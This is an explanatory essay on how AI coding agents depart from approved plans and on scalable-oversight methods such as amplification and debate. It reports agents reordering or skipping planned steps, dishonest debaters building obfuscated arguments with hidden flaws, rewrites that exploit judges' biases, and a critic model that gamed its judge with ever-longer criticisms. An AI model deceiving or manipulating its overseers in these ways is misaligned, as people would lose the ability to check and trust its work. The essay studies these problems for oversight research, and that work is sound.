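A plan is a safe stand-in only if the agent follows it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs in which agents based on four language models tried to fix real problems reported in open-source software. Felder and colleagues cite 16,991 runs, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. In other runs, the researchers removed the plan, left out a phase, added phases, changed the order or repeated the plan every five steps.

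They scored each run on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does things that the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has carried out two of the four phases in the right order and added nothing. Its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

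Compliance with the plan varied by model. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy, but followed the plan more closely on hard bugs. Devstral-small carried out all four phases in order but added others. When the researchers moved the patch ahead of the reproduction test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. A model may therefore carry out steps in a different order from the one a developer approved.

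All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan. Liu and colleagues found that incomplete plans led to worse results than no plan, partly because of a technical fault in one model. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 cases, which eventually stopped the runs.

An overseer who adds a sensible step to an agent's plan may also make the result worse. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when its plan included running the software's existing tests at the beginning and the end, probably because the long test reports distracted it from the bug. Departing from a plan isn't always a failure. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that successful runs also contained steps outside the plan, and that these seemed productive.

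Liu and colleagues changed a plan's structure while keeping the task the same, which very few studies of people have done. But their plans guided agents rather than people, and nobody reviewed or approved the plans. The researchers wrote one general plan for all the bugs, whereas plan mode produces a specific plan for each task. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow plans more closely.

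An agent can ignore parts of a plan and still pursue the goal the plan sets. In these runs, the compliance score measured whether agents tested and patched in the planned order, and no plan included a phase for asking whether the reported bug was worth fixing. Similarly, an agent that skips a test in the plan for a trash folder still builds the folder. A developer who treats the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work may therefore get less testing than the plan included, while the agent still follows the plan's most important choice, which is what to build.

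### Longer tasks

A plan's importance depends partly on how much work the agent does before someone next checks its work. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half of the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure refers to the person's working time, not the agent's. METR has since reported rapid improvement in capabilities relevant to AI research and development, so the current figure is probably higher.

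Each step of a ten-step plan covers six minutes of human work in a one-hour task and three hours in a 30-hour task. A three-hour step leaves many decisions to the agent, and the reviewer sees none of them. The agent could write a longer plan, but one practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed would read at most one page before accepting it.

Most everyday use still involves short runs. In early 2026, half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer who sees results every few minutes can notice that a trash folder isn't what users need, even if the plan didn't cover that choice. The same developer may not find out until the next morning if the agent works overnight.

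Developers could ask the agent to pause at set points. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, among respondents who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the rest. Such a check would catch an agent that starts rewriting unrelated code, but not one that follows a plan for the wrong feature. A pause after the first working version, whether or not the agent has kept to the plan, would give the developer a chance to notice that the feature is wrong.

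## Judging a model's work through its own decomposition

A pause in an agent's work helps only if the person can judge what the agent has done so far, and longer tasks make that harder. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. A common approach is to divide the work into pieces. Someone who can't check a whole market study can still check whether one price in it is right. But if the AI chooses the pieces, people judge its work within a structure that it proposed.

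### Who chooses the parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification, a training method that combines answers to easier questions into answers to harder ones. In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, a person answers a question with help from a model, and the model then learns to imitate their joint answer. The cycle repeats with the improved model. A manager deciding whether to replace crash-prone invoicing software might ask the model what the crashes cost and what a new product would cost, then combine the answers. The person chooses the smaller questions, at least at the top level. If the manager never asks about repairing the current software, the model won't learn from this example that a good answer covers repair.

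People also choose the parts in factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as dividing a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that people may be unable to divide tasks that are beyond human ability.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) left the choice to AI systems. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In an early experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes compared debate with amplification, using the choice of a destination as an example.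 In amplification, a person passes small tasks to a model, while in debate, two models each propose a destination and criticize the other's.

In theory, a judge can check a long calculation by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out the result of every step in a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about log₂(1,000,000) + 3 ≈ 23 bits. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the error.

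### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters don't always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. The debater starts with a claim that is probably true if their answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, a wrong answer rests on several false claims, and not even the dishonest debater knows which ones they are.

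Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large number, to illustrate the problem. A mathematical test can show that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but the flawed physics arguments were harder to spot because they looked like honest ones.

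Long honest arguments are also hard to trust. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion needs all of them, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all 100 are sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A judge who is 99% sure of every step should therefore expect the argument to contain a flaw. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.95% sure of each step, and few people can judge that finely. The steps of real arguments are rarely independent, which can help. If all 100 steps relied on one data source and were right or wrong together, the argument would be as reliable as a single step.

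Spot checks are unlikely to find the flaw in an argument like this. If exactly one of the 100 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find it 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, every step the judge checks is correct, just as in an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if it were wrong. Such an argument either is short or fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments, and that this problem limits amplification as well as debate.

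### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate between two models. One, the prover, divides a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks one part and challenges its estimate as too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

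Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can rate every part 90% likely to be true and still say that the whole claim is false. If the prover picks a part at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 when the part turns out to be true and loses 0.9 when it turns out to be false. Its average gain is

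0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten parts had been true, an honest prover would have gained 0.1 every time. The scoring therefore distinguishes this case from the flawed one even though nobody has located the flaw. The full protocol also rewards the prover for catching inconsistencies between the estimator's answers in successive rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every part correctly and the argument is stable. They also prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more computation than the prover.

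An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*

where a lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, two thirds of the studies of a drug might find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority changes at most 20% of the time. For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step guarantees nothing. The protocol rejects such arguments even if they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical proofs separately, with software that checks them.

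The main theorem in an early version contained an error, which three co-authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. The guarantee against dishonest provers applies on average over many questions, not to each one, and it requires models of similar ability. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, acknowledge that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion of that post, Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it should substantially change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes also said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

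A newer protocol removes the restriction to averages. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent either choose a part to examine or object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few parts. Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so one random check exposes the claim about 26% of the time and ten checks do so about 95% of the time. If the prover claims only 50 of 99, a single bad paper overturns the majority, and a random check may have a 2% chance of finding it. The opponent can then object and win, even if the prover's argument is correct. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

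Models don't necessarily behave as the theory predicts. Guan and Hou trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts, but neither role improved reliably. In one sample debate, the parts became less relevant to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's answers stayed close to 50%. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, and larger models might do better.

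### Trials with judges

Hearing two sides can help people judge which claim is true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two AI models raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one answer, and their accuracy did not change reliably (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The groups started at different levels, so the nine-point gap between their final scores is a better guide than the difference in gains. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, while group discussion after the debate added nothing.

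Debate can also persuade judges for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or exploit anchoring. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit. They used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments may have less effect. The anchoring rewrite was partly a structural change, because it altered where information appeared in the argument. Its estimated effect was 9.2 points, but the margin of error included zero.

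In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model in training solved mathematics problems while a critic argued that its solutions were wrong. The judge, a weaker AI rather than a person, stayed accurate for longer with the critic than without it. But the researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms, because in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time.

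### False steps and missing questions

All of this work mainly concerns false steps, which are wrong claims inside a breakdown. A breakdown can also fail by leaving out a question that matters. For example, an AI's memo might recommend that an office buy new software from vendor B, with sections on price, features and migration date. If the memo wrongly lists importing the office's old invoices as a feature, that is a false step, and checking the claims more carefully would expose it. But even if every claim is correct, the memo might omit the question of whether to repair the old software instead. Checking the claims wouldn't reveal that a contractor could do this for a tenth of the price.

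*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a similar gap in tests of AI models on science problems. A model can sometimes find a numerical answer by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range in which the answer must lie, without doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. The bisection may contain no errors. Only about 42% of the solutions flagged by a tool that looked for faulty steps contained a shortcut like this.

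Whether a missing question counts as an error depends on the claim under debate. Repair is irrelevant to the claim "vendor B is the best of the three vendors", but if the claim is "the office should buy from vendor B", the memo's parts don't settle it, and an opponent can object. The theory of debate largely assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. The protocol by Li and colleagues requires that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the original question, and that people can verify that they do. This requirement is reasonable for a majority vote over published papers, but much harder to meet for a manager, who would have to notice that repair is missing. Even experienced mechanics underestimated what a fault tree left out.

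| Method | Who chooses the parts | How a missing question could come up |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person, at least at the top level | The person thinks of it |
| Debate between two fixed answers | The debaters | It helps one of the two answers |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | No direct way; the theory assumes that the parts settle the claim |
| Debate with a question about the whole argument | The debaters | The opponent argues that the parts don't support the conclusion |
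| Rival breakdown | Another person or model | The other breakdown includes it |

Barnes and Christiano introduced the question about the whole argument because they found that dishonest debaters could make a series of true claims with a misleading implication. An opponent who could challenge only one claim at a time couldn't rebut that implication. Their "meta-debate" question is which answer is better given everything both sides have said in the round. An opponent could use it to argue that a comparison of three vendors doesn't show that the office needs any of them.

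This is probably the most direct remedy in the debate literature, but it works only if the opponent comes up with repair as an option and has an incentive to mention it. A model arguing for vendor C has no such incentive, because repair would defeat its own answer too. Two models may also share a blind spot, as the five models did when they all gave the same advice about cleanliness. Letting the opponent propose its own answer would help with the incentive, and using a different model or a colleague might help with shared blind spots. The trials with human judges can't show how well any of this works, because they gave the judges two fixed answers, one of which was always correct.

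### A review procedure for the invoicing memo

A manager who receives an AI's memo recommending vendor B could review it in five steps. Nobody has tested the steps together, and their times are rough estimates.

| Step | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch the parts before reading the memo | Indirectly supported | 10 minutes, and some risk of settling on a view too early |
| Request a rival breakdown | Indirectly supported | 10 minutes, mostly for reading |
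| List what both breakdowns omit | Untested | 15 minutes |
| State what rejection would lead to | Untested | 5 minutes |
| Review the memo | Tested, with mixed results | 30 minutes or more |

The sketch can be a few questions, such as what the crashes cost, whether anyone can fix the fault, what a new product would cost, and when the office could switch. Students who planned their own stories before an AI drafted them produced more varied work, which gives this step some support. Questions are safer than a provisional answer because writers who had to take a position before getting an AI's text raised fewer counterclaims.

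To get a rival breakdown, the manager should give a different model the folder and the problem, but not the first memo. Asking "Our invoicing software crashes every week; what do we need to decide?" leaves repair open as an option, while "help us choose new software" will probably produce another vendor outline. This advice draws on Carro and colleagues, whose participants did better after hearing two sides, although those sides offered rival answers rather than rival structures. The manager should use the second breakdown to look for gaps rather than to choose between the two, since people who chose between two AI plans did hardly better than chance.

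The manager can look for what both breakdowns omit by matching each document in the folder to a part. A contractor's quote that fits no part suggests that both left out repair. Matching documents won't reveal the option of hiring a bookkeeping firm, because nothing in the folder mentions one. To find that option, the manager could state the objective as an outcome, as the Green Book recommends, and ask who else could get invoices out on time. The closest evidence on whether such a question works is the fault-tree experiment, in which asking students to judge the tree's completeness helped only partly.

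Next, the manager writes down what will happen if they reject the memo. If each weekly crash takes four hours of staff time, the team loses about 52 hours by waiting three months. That might be acceptable if it gives the contractor time to attempt a repair. As in the setter model, a manager who overestimates the harm from rejecting a plan may approve a poor one.

The manager checks the memo itself only after that, starting with the claims that could change the recommendation. If vendor B wins only because it can finish the migration before the busy season, that date is worth confirming by phone. If B costs half as much, a small error in the price wouldn't change the recommendation. The evidence for careful review is mixed. In the Waypoint experiment, it led developers to make more requests but didn't measurably improve the software.

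The full procedure takes over an hour, which is reasonable for a purchase that will bind the office for years. If head office has already decided to replace the software, the manager can leave out the option of repairing it and use the same steps to look for overlooked vendors or migration problems.
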